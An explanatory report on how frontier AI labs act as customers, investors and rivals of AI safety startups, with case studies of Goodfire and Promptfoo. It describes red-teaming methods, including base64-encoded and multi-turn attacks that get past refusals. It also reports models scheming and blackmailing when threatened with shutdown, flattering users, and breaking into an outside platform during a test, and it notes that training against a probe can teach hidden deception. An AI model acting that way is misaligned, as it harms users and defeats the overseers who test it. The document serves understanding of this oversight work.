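# Frontier AI labs as customers, investors and competitors of AI safety startups

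## How safety startups depend on a few AI labs

AI safety startups sell testing, monitoring, interpretability or security for AI systems. The models in those systems come mostly from a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, known as frontier labs because they train the most capable general-purpose AI. The same lab may be a startup's largest customer and a shareholder while also controlling access to the model the startup wants to examine and making a competing tool.

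The leading labs have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, as CNBC (2026) reported, while METR, a prominent outside evaluator of AI models, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation, including government institutes, has a few hundred full-time employees.

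### What the startups sell, and who buys

An evaluation tests a model on a set of questions or tasks, either to measure what it can do or to detect bad behaviour. Vals AI, for instance, builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that measure how well models perform on work from particular industries. Its chief executive told CNBC that the firm had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August.

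Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs a standing competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, an announcement on its own site (Link, 2026). Gray Swan uses the record of these attacks to train an automated attacker, Shade. It also uses the record for Cygnal, its guardrail, which blocks model behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. Guardrails often use a second AI model, known as a guardrail model or safety classifier, to compare each input or output with a policy.

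Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor that follows AI agents as they work and raises an alarm when it detects a failure. Agents are programs that let a model act for itself, for example by running code. Apollo Research advertises that Watcher detects more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. A newer version also blocks actions, and according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, it catches 93% of severe failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic and whose clients include OpenAI, works on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations instead of judging it only by its answers.

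Frontier labs buy evaluations and red teaming before they release a model, and summarise the results in the system card they publish with it, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Guardrails and monitors appeal more to deployers, companies that use AI models in their products or operations without training them. Gray Swan has over 20 customers across labs and deployers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, urges founders to look beyond the labs, since most AI deployment happens elsewhere.

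A third-party evaluator is any outside organisation that tests a lab's models or safety practices. Brundage and colleagues note that private evaluators are typically nonprofits. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it acknowledges using a significant number of free tokens from them (tokens are the units in which labs meter the use of a model). A for-profit firm, by contrast, has investors who expect a return, so it needs more customers each year.

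In January 2026, Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for research and evaluations was growing and that it would struggle to meet this demand at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and reserved board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of both the company and its funders.

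### Four ties to a lab

Larkfield, an invented firm, has twelve employees, tests models for dangerous capabilities and sells a guardrail on the side. Its annual revenue is $5 million, of which $3 million comes from a single lab, and it spends $4 million a year.

That contract is the lab's most obvious source of power over Larkfield. If the lab does not renew it, Larkfield will have $2 million in revenue and $4 million in expenses, and may have to lay off half its staff. This exposure is called customer concentration, the share of a firm's revenue that comes from its few largest customers. One customer provides 60% of Larkfield's revenue. A separate problem is issuer pays, in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, as companies pay the agencies that rate their bonds. With twenty equal customers, Larkfield would still have this problem whenever a lab hired it to test a model,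 but losing an angry lab's business would cost it only 5% of its revenue.

OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This protects an assessor's fee for the current job, but the lab can still give the next contract to someone else. Brundage and colleagues warn that competing for contracts from the companies they examine could bias assessors, perhaps unconsciously, towards keeping the client happy.

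Suppose next that the lab buys a tenth of Larkfield. Larkfield gains money and an endorsement, but the lab may ask for a board seat or a look at the accounts. When Larkfield next raises money, other investors will want to know whether the lab is joining in and, if not, why. Rival labs may also hesitate to send an unreleased model to a company that a competitor partly owns, which would make Larkfield even more dependent on a few customers. Some assessors may also own stock in the labs, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, because part of the technical talent comes from the labs and usually cannot sell its shares for a certain period.

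Even an evaluator that refuses the labs' money depends on them for model access, which is permission to use a model, from the public interface up to unreleased versions and training records. Outside software normally reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and charges for use. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Access to training data, source code and internal documents is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

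Larkfield needs the lab's consent to test anything beyond the public version, and the lab can refuse or allow only a few days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which a third-party evaluation can be called independent, 20 business days or more are often necessary. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant the short window as a punishment, and other evaluators describe being similarly rushed. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the short windows and tight usage limits exist because the arrangement is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger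 can't keep up*.

The guardrail exposes Larkfield to a different access problem. If the guardrail runs on the lab's model, Larkfield faces platform risk, the danger that a supplier whose technology a firm has built its product on will change its terms, cut off access or enter the same market. Apollo Research faces some of this risk because it designed Watcher Live to work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A supplier can also harm a firm without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that change settings without warning, or that swap in weaker models when demand overloads their systems.

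A lab can also do Larkfield's work itself. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal, so a lab can compare Larkfield's price for testing with the cost of using its own staff. The threat to Larkfield's guardrail is commoditization, in which a product becomes interchangeable with others and its price falls towards the cost of running it. Suppose Larkfield charges $1 per thousand checks, which cost it 20 cents in computing, and the lab then publishes a free guardrail model of similar quality. Any customer with the engineers to run that model can get similar checks for about 20 cents, so Larkfield must cut its price or offer something the free model lacks, such as tuning to the customer's own rules. The lab may not intend to hurt Larkfield, because a free safety tool makes the lab's own models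 easier to adopt.

Sometimes a lab is both a startup's client and its competitor for the same kind of tool. In September 2026, in a pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research attacked Codex auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes joint work to mitigate the weaknesses it found. Apollo was also building its own product, Watcher, for the same coding agent. Each weakness that Apollo helps OpenAI fix makes the built-in reviewer a better substitute for Watcher.

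### What the startup has to bargain with

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who holds Apollo's first mission seat, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power". This is nearly true when a small evaluator wants access to an unreleased model next week, but less true for a firm like Larkfield over several years.

Evaluation skill is scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If Larkfield is one of three that can test a model's grasp of virology, a lab with a launch date cannot easily replace it. Demand for evaluators has also jumped. After OpenAI's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR for the investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since both promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access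 to its internal systems (OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors").

Larkfield can also sell credibility, which a lab cannot produce in-house. Gray Swan advertises that 11 recent system cards cite it, and the labs benefit from the citations too, because readers have more reason to trust a result from outside. Larkfield's credibility depends on its willingness to report bad news. If a lab became known for punishing its testers, its next clean report would persuade nobody. This gives labs a reason not to punish Larkfield, but only if outsiders would hear of it, and Brundage and colleagues describe almost all the contracts as confidential and ad hoc.

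The most direct way for a startup to depend less on a lab is to find other customers. If Larkfield sells its guardrail to deployers for another $4 million a year, the lab's share of its revenue drops from 60% to a third. But having the lab as a customer helps Larkfield win those deployers. One of Gray Swan's investors praised the company by saying that only a handful of security vendors have frontier labs as customers. If the lab leaves, Larkfield loses the fee and perhaps some of its appeal to deployers.

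Laws are beginning to require labs to buy some safety services. Illinois' SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), makes large frontier developers hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the state's rules, though the developers still choose the auditor.

### The labs' case

Labs would have reasons for these arrangements even if they wanted strict assessors, because they have the models and much of the expertise. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could make it do. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, and it changed the procedure in response to their recommendations. The Frontier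 Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, wants outside assessments to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. It sees them as a complement to internal testing because, it argues, internal teams know their own systems deeply.

A bank will pay for a guardrail for its own chatbot but has little reason to fund tests of an unreleased model. Donors do pay for such tests, including METR's, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the funding concentrated in a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) holds that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. Anthropic has chosen to pay its first embedded evaluator directly because of the urgency, but says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

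This is a good reason for labs to fund outside testing, but a weaker one for the lab funding a test to also choose the tester, set the dates and approve the text.

### Five questions for any firm

Labs' approval of publications matters because the public can't use findings that stay private. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require assessors to submit research publications for written approval. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The effect of this review can be small. When OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 post on gpt-oss, it asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, and METR (2025) reported that its conclusions did not change. Labs want to protect their trade secrets, but those secrets can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's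 call for independent reviews*.

The ties differ from firm to firm, and these questions bring them out:

1. Who pays the firm, and how much of its revenue comes from each lab?
2. Who owns it, and do its staff own shares in a lab?
3. Who controls access to the models that it tests or builds on?
4. Who competes with it, and does a lab sell or give away something similar?
5. What could the firm publish, and who had to approve it first?

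## Goodfire: backed by Anthropic, hired by OpenAI

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has dealt with frontier labs as customers, investors and competitors. Anthropic bought a small stake in it in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI considered buying the whole company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the lab and study its models during training. Both labs also have their own interpretability researchers, and Goodfire needs permission to look inside either lab's closed models.

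### How Goodfire looks inside a model

A language model is a network of simulated neurons. As the model processes text, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates with a model of three neurons. A researcher runs the model on various texts about cats and averages each neuron's activations, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number and adds the results. A text that produces 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.39, while one that produces 0, 0.9 and 0 scores zero, so the first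 is more likely to involve cats. In principle, the same method works for texts in which the model lies. Adding the direction to the activations while the model runs can also push its output towards the concept.

Mapping a whole model is a bigger job. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, and gave up. In 2023 they had more success using smaller AI models to find combinations of neurons, known as features. By 2025 this approach had disappointed them too, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text unrelated to religion.

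Goodfire sells tools built on research of this kind. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, it promised that its first platform, Ember, would let customers discover knowledge hidden in a model and shape the model's behaviour from the inside. Its newer product, Silico, combines a workspace for training and debugging models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. The agent costs $1,000 a month, according to Labenz in *Thinking in Silico*.

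All this requires white-box access. A red-teaming firm can attack a closed model through its API, but an API doesn't normally expose activations, so Goodfire needs either an open model or the owner's consent. The nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes its whole process for refining models after their initial training. Goodfire used this record to predict changes in behaviour before a full training run, trace a drop in safety to individual training examples, and test targeted corrections. No outsider could do the same for a leading lab's model unless the lab opened up its training data.

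### Three funding rounds and a fund

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, in a seed round led by the venture firm Lightspeed. It was already a public benefit corporation, according to Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Two of the three founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting startup. The third, Tom McGrath, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.)

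In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a Series A led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic took part, investing $1 million according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a summary of The Information's reporting by the Chinese news site IT之家. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable and steerable.

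In February 2026, Goodfire raised a $150 million Series B led by B Capital, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline understates the round, lists Menlo and Lightspeed among the returning investors. It does not name Anthropic, but the list ends with "others". Anthropic's reported contribution is less than half a percent of the $207 million Goodfire raised across the three rounds.

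Accounts differ on how Anthropic invested in Goodfire, but Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) shows that it did so first through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million venture fund for young AI companies that it runs with Menlo, and later directly. Menlo's part of the 2024 seed investment came from the fund, and Goodfire was one of the first companies the fund backed. In the Series A, Anthropic also invested in its own name, its first direct investment in another company. The $1 million was therefore the direct investment. Any interest Anthropic has in the fund's seed stake would be additional, and must also be small, because at least seven investors shared a $7 million round.

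OpenAI has a comparable fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests money from outside partners such as Microsoft. In the same month as Goodfire's Series A, it co-led a $43 million round for Adaptive Security, which trains employees to recognise AI-generated impersonation. Adaptive does not examine the models of OpenAI's competitors, so this stake creates less of a conflict of interest than a lab's stake in an interpretability firm.

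### What Anthropic's stake can be worth

Neither Goodfire nor Anthropic has announced the size of Anthropic's stake. Anthropic's $1 million bought at most 2% of Goodfire, which must have been worth at least the $50 million in cash it had just received. The stake was certainly smaller than 2%, because the founders, employees and seed investors also owned shares.

Anthropic supplied a fiftieth of the money in the Series A, so if the whole round bought 20% of the company, a common proportion for a Series A, Anthropic received 0.4%. If the $1.25 billion valuation in February includes the cash from the Series B, the new shares made up 12% of the company and diluted Anthropic's holding to about 0.35%. That would be worth roughly $4.4 million at the February valuation, or $18 million if OpenAI had bought Goodfire for $5 billion. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion the month before it invested, according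 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, so it has little financial reason to care about either sum.

Venture investors, even those with small stakes, usually receive preferred shares, whose holders vote as a group on some decisions, often including a sale of the company. But regular financial information commonly goes only to investors above a minimum size, and board seats mostly go to whoever leads a round. Under these conventions, Anthropic could not block a sale alone and might not see Goodfire's accounts. Goodfire and Menlo did not disclose in their announcements whether Anthropic negotiated better terms, such as a board observer or a guaranteed right to invest in later rounds.

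Menlo has more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic does. Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board with the Series A, and Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. A director normally sees major contracts and votes on takeover offers. Das has a legal duty to act for Goodfire, but his firm also gains when Anthropic does well. If Anthropic's interests ever affected a decision at Goodfire, it would more likely be through Menlo's board seat than through Anthropic's own stake of a third of a percent.

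### The offer from OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, The Information reported. An OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it in some other way, according to unnamed people cited in IT之家's summary. The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

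The two companies did not agree on a sale. Mowshowitz (2026), analyzing the agreement that followed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes the report to mean that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

This commercial reasoning makes sense. To study a model from the inside, Goodfire needs the model's owner to share some of its most closely guarded secrets. Google or Anthropic would be very unlikely to do that for a subsidiary of OpenAI, so Goodfire would probably have lost every other lab as a customer if it had sold. Goodfire could also afford to refuse, having raised $150 million only months earlier. The fictional Larkfield, which relies on one lab for most of its revenue, would have found it much harder to say no.

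Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In October 2026 Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. He gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together at random. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail.

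Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron may do something different in combination with others.

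*I Can See Everything*, by Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the essay. Some OpenAI employees called it historic, while interpretability specialists were calmer. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but that the 1.7% figure and the later, much higher ones are not directly comparable. Much of Goodfire's value to a lab therefore depends on a research claim that specialists still dispute.

### Competing with the labs' own teams

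Goodfire's researchers learned much of their trade at labs that now run rival teams. Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Nanda works on McGrath's old team at DeepMind.

Anthropic's team may be the most serious competitor. When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it said some of the money would go to deeper research in mechanistic interpretability. A month later it invested $1 million in Goodfire. Anthropic's work also shapes how others describe the field. Astral Codex Ten's list of interpretability techniques is loosely inspired by an essay by Benjamin Sturgeon, which follows the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Other labs release some of their research for free. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a downloadable collection of feature maps for its open Gemma models.

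An in-house team can study any version of a model at any time without negotiating access. Goodfire can study open models freely, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is unknown whether Goodfire's recent methods work on the labs' undisclosed designs. The OpenAI agreement should help Goodfire find out.

It also lets OpenAI's engineers watch Goodfire at work. A new interpretability method is most useful to a lab when engineers build it into the training system, but by then they understand the method and may no longer need Goodfire. There are also few frontier labs, and each would rather keep a good method to itself than share it with competitors. Goodfire therefore has a strong commercial reason to seek other customers. Work-Bench, an investor since the seed round, lists the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology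 research organisation, among Goodfire's partners. Goodfire identified a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease in a model built by Prima Mente.

OpenAI's $5 billion offer suggests, though, that the labs' own teams aren't good enough for every purpose. OpenAI wanted Goodfire's technology to understand its own models better, according to IT之家, and those models had just surprised it. Goodfire's people are hard to replace, and some of the labs' best interpretability researchers have already left to join it.

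### Assessment or contract work?

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its platform to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from training. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the results and will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on.

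Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, but he says this looks a lot like contract work, and the terms support his description. An assessment normally starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, and its results go to someone other than the company that made the claim. Apollo Research, for example, will examine four specific claims about OpenAI's models and report on them publicly. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's task contains no such claim. Finding a fault in a training run and helping to fix it is useful, but outsiders still don't know whether the finished model is safe.

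Goodfire's methods make it harder to both help train a model and assess it. If a probe detects deception in a model and the lab trains the model until the probe stops reacting, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. In the second case, the model looks better, but an assessor can no longer rely on the probe. Balsam and McGrath acknowledged in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that their techniques for guiding training were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. They also argued that the details matter a lot and that AI is advancing too fast to leave any approach unexplored. OpenAI's summary of the agreement leaves open whether Goodfire's measurements will be used in training or only to monitor it.

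Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, made a broader objection. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get access like an employee's "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can publish their findings after it redacts confidential information.

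OpenAI can reasonably hire Goodfire as a consultant, but counting the work as outside scrutiny is a problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI had promised independent assessments of its safety controls. Goodfire's work could count towards that promise only if Goodfire also published what it found, including faults that OpenAI had failed to fix.

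There is little evidence so far of how Goodfire would handle bad news about a lab it depends on. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published after Anthropic became a shareholder, criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. It described how ChatGPT had begun to flatter users extravagantly after an update, and how Claude had learned to scheme and blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Both failures were already public, and Anthropic had found the second itself, so criticising them was a much easier test than publishing an unknown fault in an unreleased OpenAI model would be.

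OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not mention that Anthropic owns part of the company. Goodfire had announced the stake in 2025, and The Information called the startup "Anthropic-backed" on the day of the agreement. But someone who reads only the assessment terms would not learn that a competitor of OpenAI owns part of the company assessing it.

The stake is a third of a percent, which is unlikely to influence what Goodfire reports. The takeover talks are a bigger conflict of interest. Goodfire's founders, employees and investors know that OpenAI was recently willing to pay them more than $5 billion, and a harsh report might make it less willing to do so again. OpenAI's description of the work, in the same quoted passage, also omits the talks.

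## Promptfoo: bought by OpenAI, while rivals went to cybersecurity firms

Goodfire stayed independent, but Promptfoo, a 23-person company that makes a popular red-teaming tool, agreed in March 2026 to sell itself to OpenAI. Between August 2024 and September 2025, established security companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks bought six startups with related products. Those buyers do not compete to build frontier models, so their customers have different worries from Promptfoo's customers.

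### How Promptfoo attacks an application

Ian Webster led the engineers who built language-model products at the chat service Discord. He found that ordinary security scanners didn't help with these products, because they can't detect problems such as a chatbot promising a customer something it has no authority to give. Webster wrote his own tool on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, and published the code for anyone to use. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024.

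Promptfoo's *Getting started* includes the example of a travel chatbot for people on a budget. The developer first describes what the chatbot is for, who uses it and what users must not see, such as information about other customers. Promptfoo uses this description to tailor its attacks and judge the chatbot's replies. The developer then gives Promptfoo a target, which can be a web address, a page in a browser or a model on its own. The tool runs on the developer's computer, so it can also reach systems inside a company's private network.

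Plugins then write the attacks. Each targets one kind of weakness, and together they cover more than 50, from leaks of personal data to hate speech. For the travel chatbot, a plugin might write a message from a man who has lost his wife's itinerary and wants the address of her hotel. The developer also picks strategies, which change how an attack arrives. One strategy encodes the message in base64, which makes text look like a random string of characters, in case the chatbot refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one. Others spread the attack over a conversation. The tool reads each reply and adapts its next message until the attack succeeds or the tool reaches its limit on attempts, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*.

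A Promptfoo run produces several hundred attacks. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security company NVISO, describes the three models in a typical run: the target, an attacker that writes the messages and a grader that passes or fails each reply, depending on whether the attack worked. Promptfoo's report sorts the failures by type and severity, shows the exact messages that caused them and suggests fixes. In September 2025 the tool added a risk score from 0 to 10, which a company can use to block a release automatically, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*.

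The grader's scoring of borderline replies can decide a close comparison. Suppose a bank is choosing between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and sends 300 attacks to each. The grader counts 12 failures for OpenAI's model and 15 for Anthropic's. If it wrongly counted four of Anthropic's replies as failures, Anthropic's model did better.

Even before the sale, Promptfoo's default grader was OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. The default attacker also comes from OpenAI. Users can replace both, for example with an open model on their own computer, but those who tested a competitor's model with the default settings were already relying on OpenAI's model to grade it.

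### A free tool with a paid version

Promptfoo published its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell it. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes the business as open-core, meaning that the basic product is free and large organisations pay for extras. The free version works with models from every supported supplier but caps the number of red-team attacks. The enterprise version adds features such as team accounts and audit logs. Since September 2025, enterprise customers have been able to pay by the number of red-team tests they run.

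In July 2025 Promptfoo raised $18.4 million in a Series A led by Insight Partners, with Andreessen Horowitz taking part. Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* puts Promptfoo's total funding at $23 million and its valuation after the round at $86 million. On those figures, the Series A investors received about a fifth of the company.

OpenAI and Promptfoo both claim that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500 use the tool. Webster and D'Angelo also count 130,000 developers who use it every month in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. These numbers are better evidence of the free tool's reach than of revenue, since a single engineer can install it without asking anyone. When they announced the sale, neither company said how many customers pay for the enterprise version.

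### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The best available indication is Promptfoo's $86 million valuation from eight months earlier.

OpenAI bought Promptfoo for Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Early users of Frontier include HP, Uber and the insurer State Farm, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. OpenAI plans to build automated red teaming into the platform, so that a company can check an agent for data leaks or misuse of its tools while building it. Frontier will also keep records of the tests, which customers can use to meet their compliance obligations.

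OpenAI said it would continue to build the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo also promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting a wide range of model makers and that the team would look after existing customers. Neither announcement specified how long these promises would last. Promptfoo's team had joined OpenAI by March 16, according to a notice Promptfoo added to its code repository.

### Since the sale

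Promptfoo still tests Anthropic's models. By late November 2026, its documentation page *Anthropic* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and suggested replacements for retired Claude models. OpenAI does not need Anthropic's permission to offer this, because customers connect Promptfoo to Claude with their own Anthropic accounts and send the requests from their own computers. Anthropic could hardly block the tool without inconveniencing its own paying customers.

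Developers also continued to maintain Promptfoo until at least early June. The package index ecosyste.ms records 411 versions between May 2023 and May 2026, an average of about eleven a month. The latest came out on May 28, ten weeks after Promptfoo joined OpenAI, and developers were still adding code on June 7. These figures are not enough to tell whether releases slowed after the sale. Promptfoo had been slower to publish its monthly summaries of new features, and in April the latest was still January's.

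In June, OpenAI announced in a migration guide (OpenAI, 2026) that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep Promptfoo going. Evals kept a customer's test results in OpenAI's dashboard, whereas Promptfoo keeps the tests in a file that customers can store with their own code and run against models from other companies. Customers who leave OpenAI can take their tests with them, so in this respect the purchase has made OpenAI's customers less dependent on it.

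OpenAI's progress with Frontier is harder to judge. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo for open-source work on its developer page *Red teaming*, where it also offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. The service may well use Promptfoo's technology, but OpenAI does not specify the technology there or mention Frontier.

It is also unclear whether customers have left. In August 2026 Promptfoo's *Red Teaming for AI Applications* still listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Shopify among its users. This is weak evidence that they stayed, because a company can leave old names on a sales page for years, and the list doesn't show whether anyone renewed a paid contract. If Anthropic's teams still use the tool, they are testing their products with software that their main competitor controls.

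### The sales to security companies

Companies that already sold firewalls, antivirus software or code scanners bought most of the best-known startups in this market. The table lists six of these sales alongside Promptfoo's, with the month each buyer announced the deal.

| Startup | What it sold | Buyer | Announced | Price given with the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Testing and filtering for AI models | Cisco | August 2024 | None |
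| Protect AI | Scanning and protection for AI models | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | None |
| Invariant Labs | Security for AI agents | Snyk | June 2025 | None |
| Prompt Security | Control of employees' use of AI tools | SentinelOne | August 2025 | None |
| CalypsoAI | Red teaming and guardrails | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Guardrails | Check Point | September 2025 | None |
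| Promptfoo | Evaluation and red teaming | OpenAI | March 2026 | None |

In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a London company whose software helped businesses write and test prompts, but did not buy the software. Humanloop shut it down and its customers had to find a replacement, whereas Promptfoo's customers still have a working tool.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI was in early talks to acquire another company, Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

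### Labs and security companies as buyers

It isn't possible to tell which kind of buyer pays more, because only F5 announced a price. Press estimates for some of the other sales are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the buyers did not confirm them when they announced the deals. OpenAI's reported offer of more than $5 billion for Goodfire is also a poor guide, since Goodfire had hard-to-find researchers and a valuation more than fourteen times Promptfoo's.

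Cisco built Robust Intelligence's technology into AI Defense, and Palo Alto Networks built Protect AI's into Prisma AIRS. Both products are for large companies, which often buy their security tools from a few big suppliers. This arrangement suits a bank that already has a Cisco contract, but not a developer working alone. Both can still use Promptfoo's free version.

OpenAI's ownership is likely to put buyers off the paid version. A company that builds everything on Claude may not want to buy its security testing from OpenAI, and a rival lab is very unlikely to give OpenAI a list of the weaknesses in an unreleased model. Either could run the free tool on its own machines instead. But the scanner normally uses Promptfoo's cloud service to write its attacks, so a cautious user would have to supply its own attack model as well as its own grader. The MIT licence lets anyone keep using the published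 code, but it does not oblige OpenAI to keep running the cloud service or to release future improvements on the same terms.

Cisco, by contrast, gains little if a customer picks OpenAI's model over Anthropic's, so it is a more natural judge between them. But it has a different bias, because companies that sell filters for AI applications earn more when the underlying models are easy to trick. Their red-team reports can end with a recommendation to buy the filter, whereas a lab at least has a reason to fix the model.

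### Does the tester need to be neutral?

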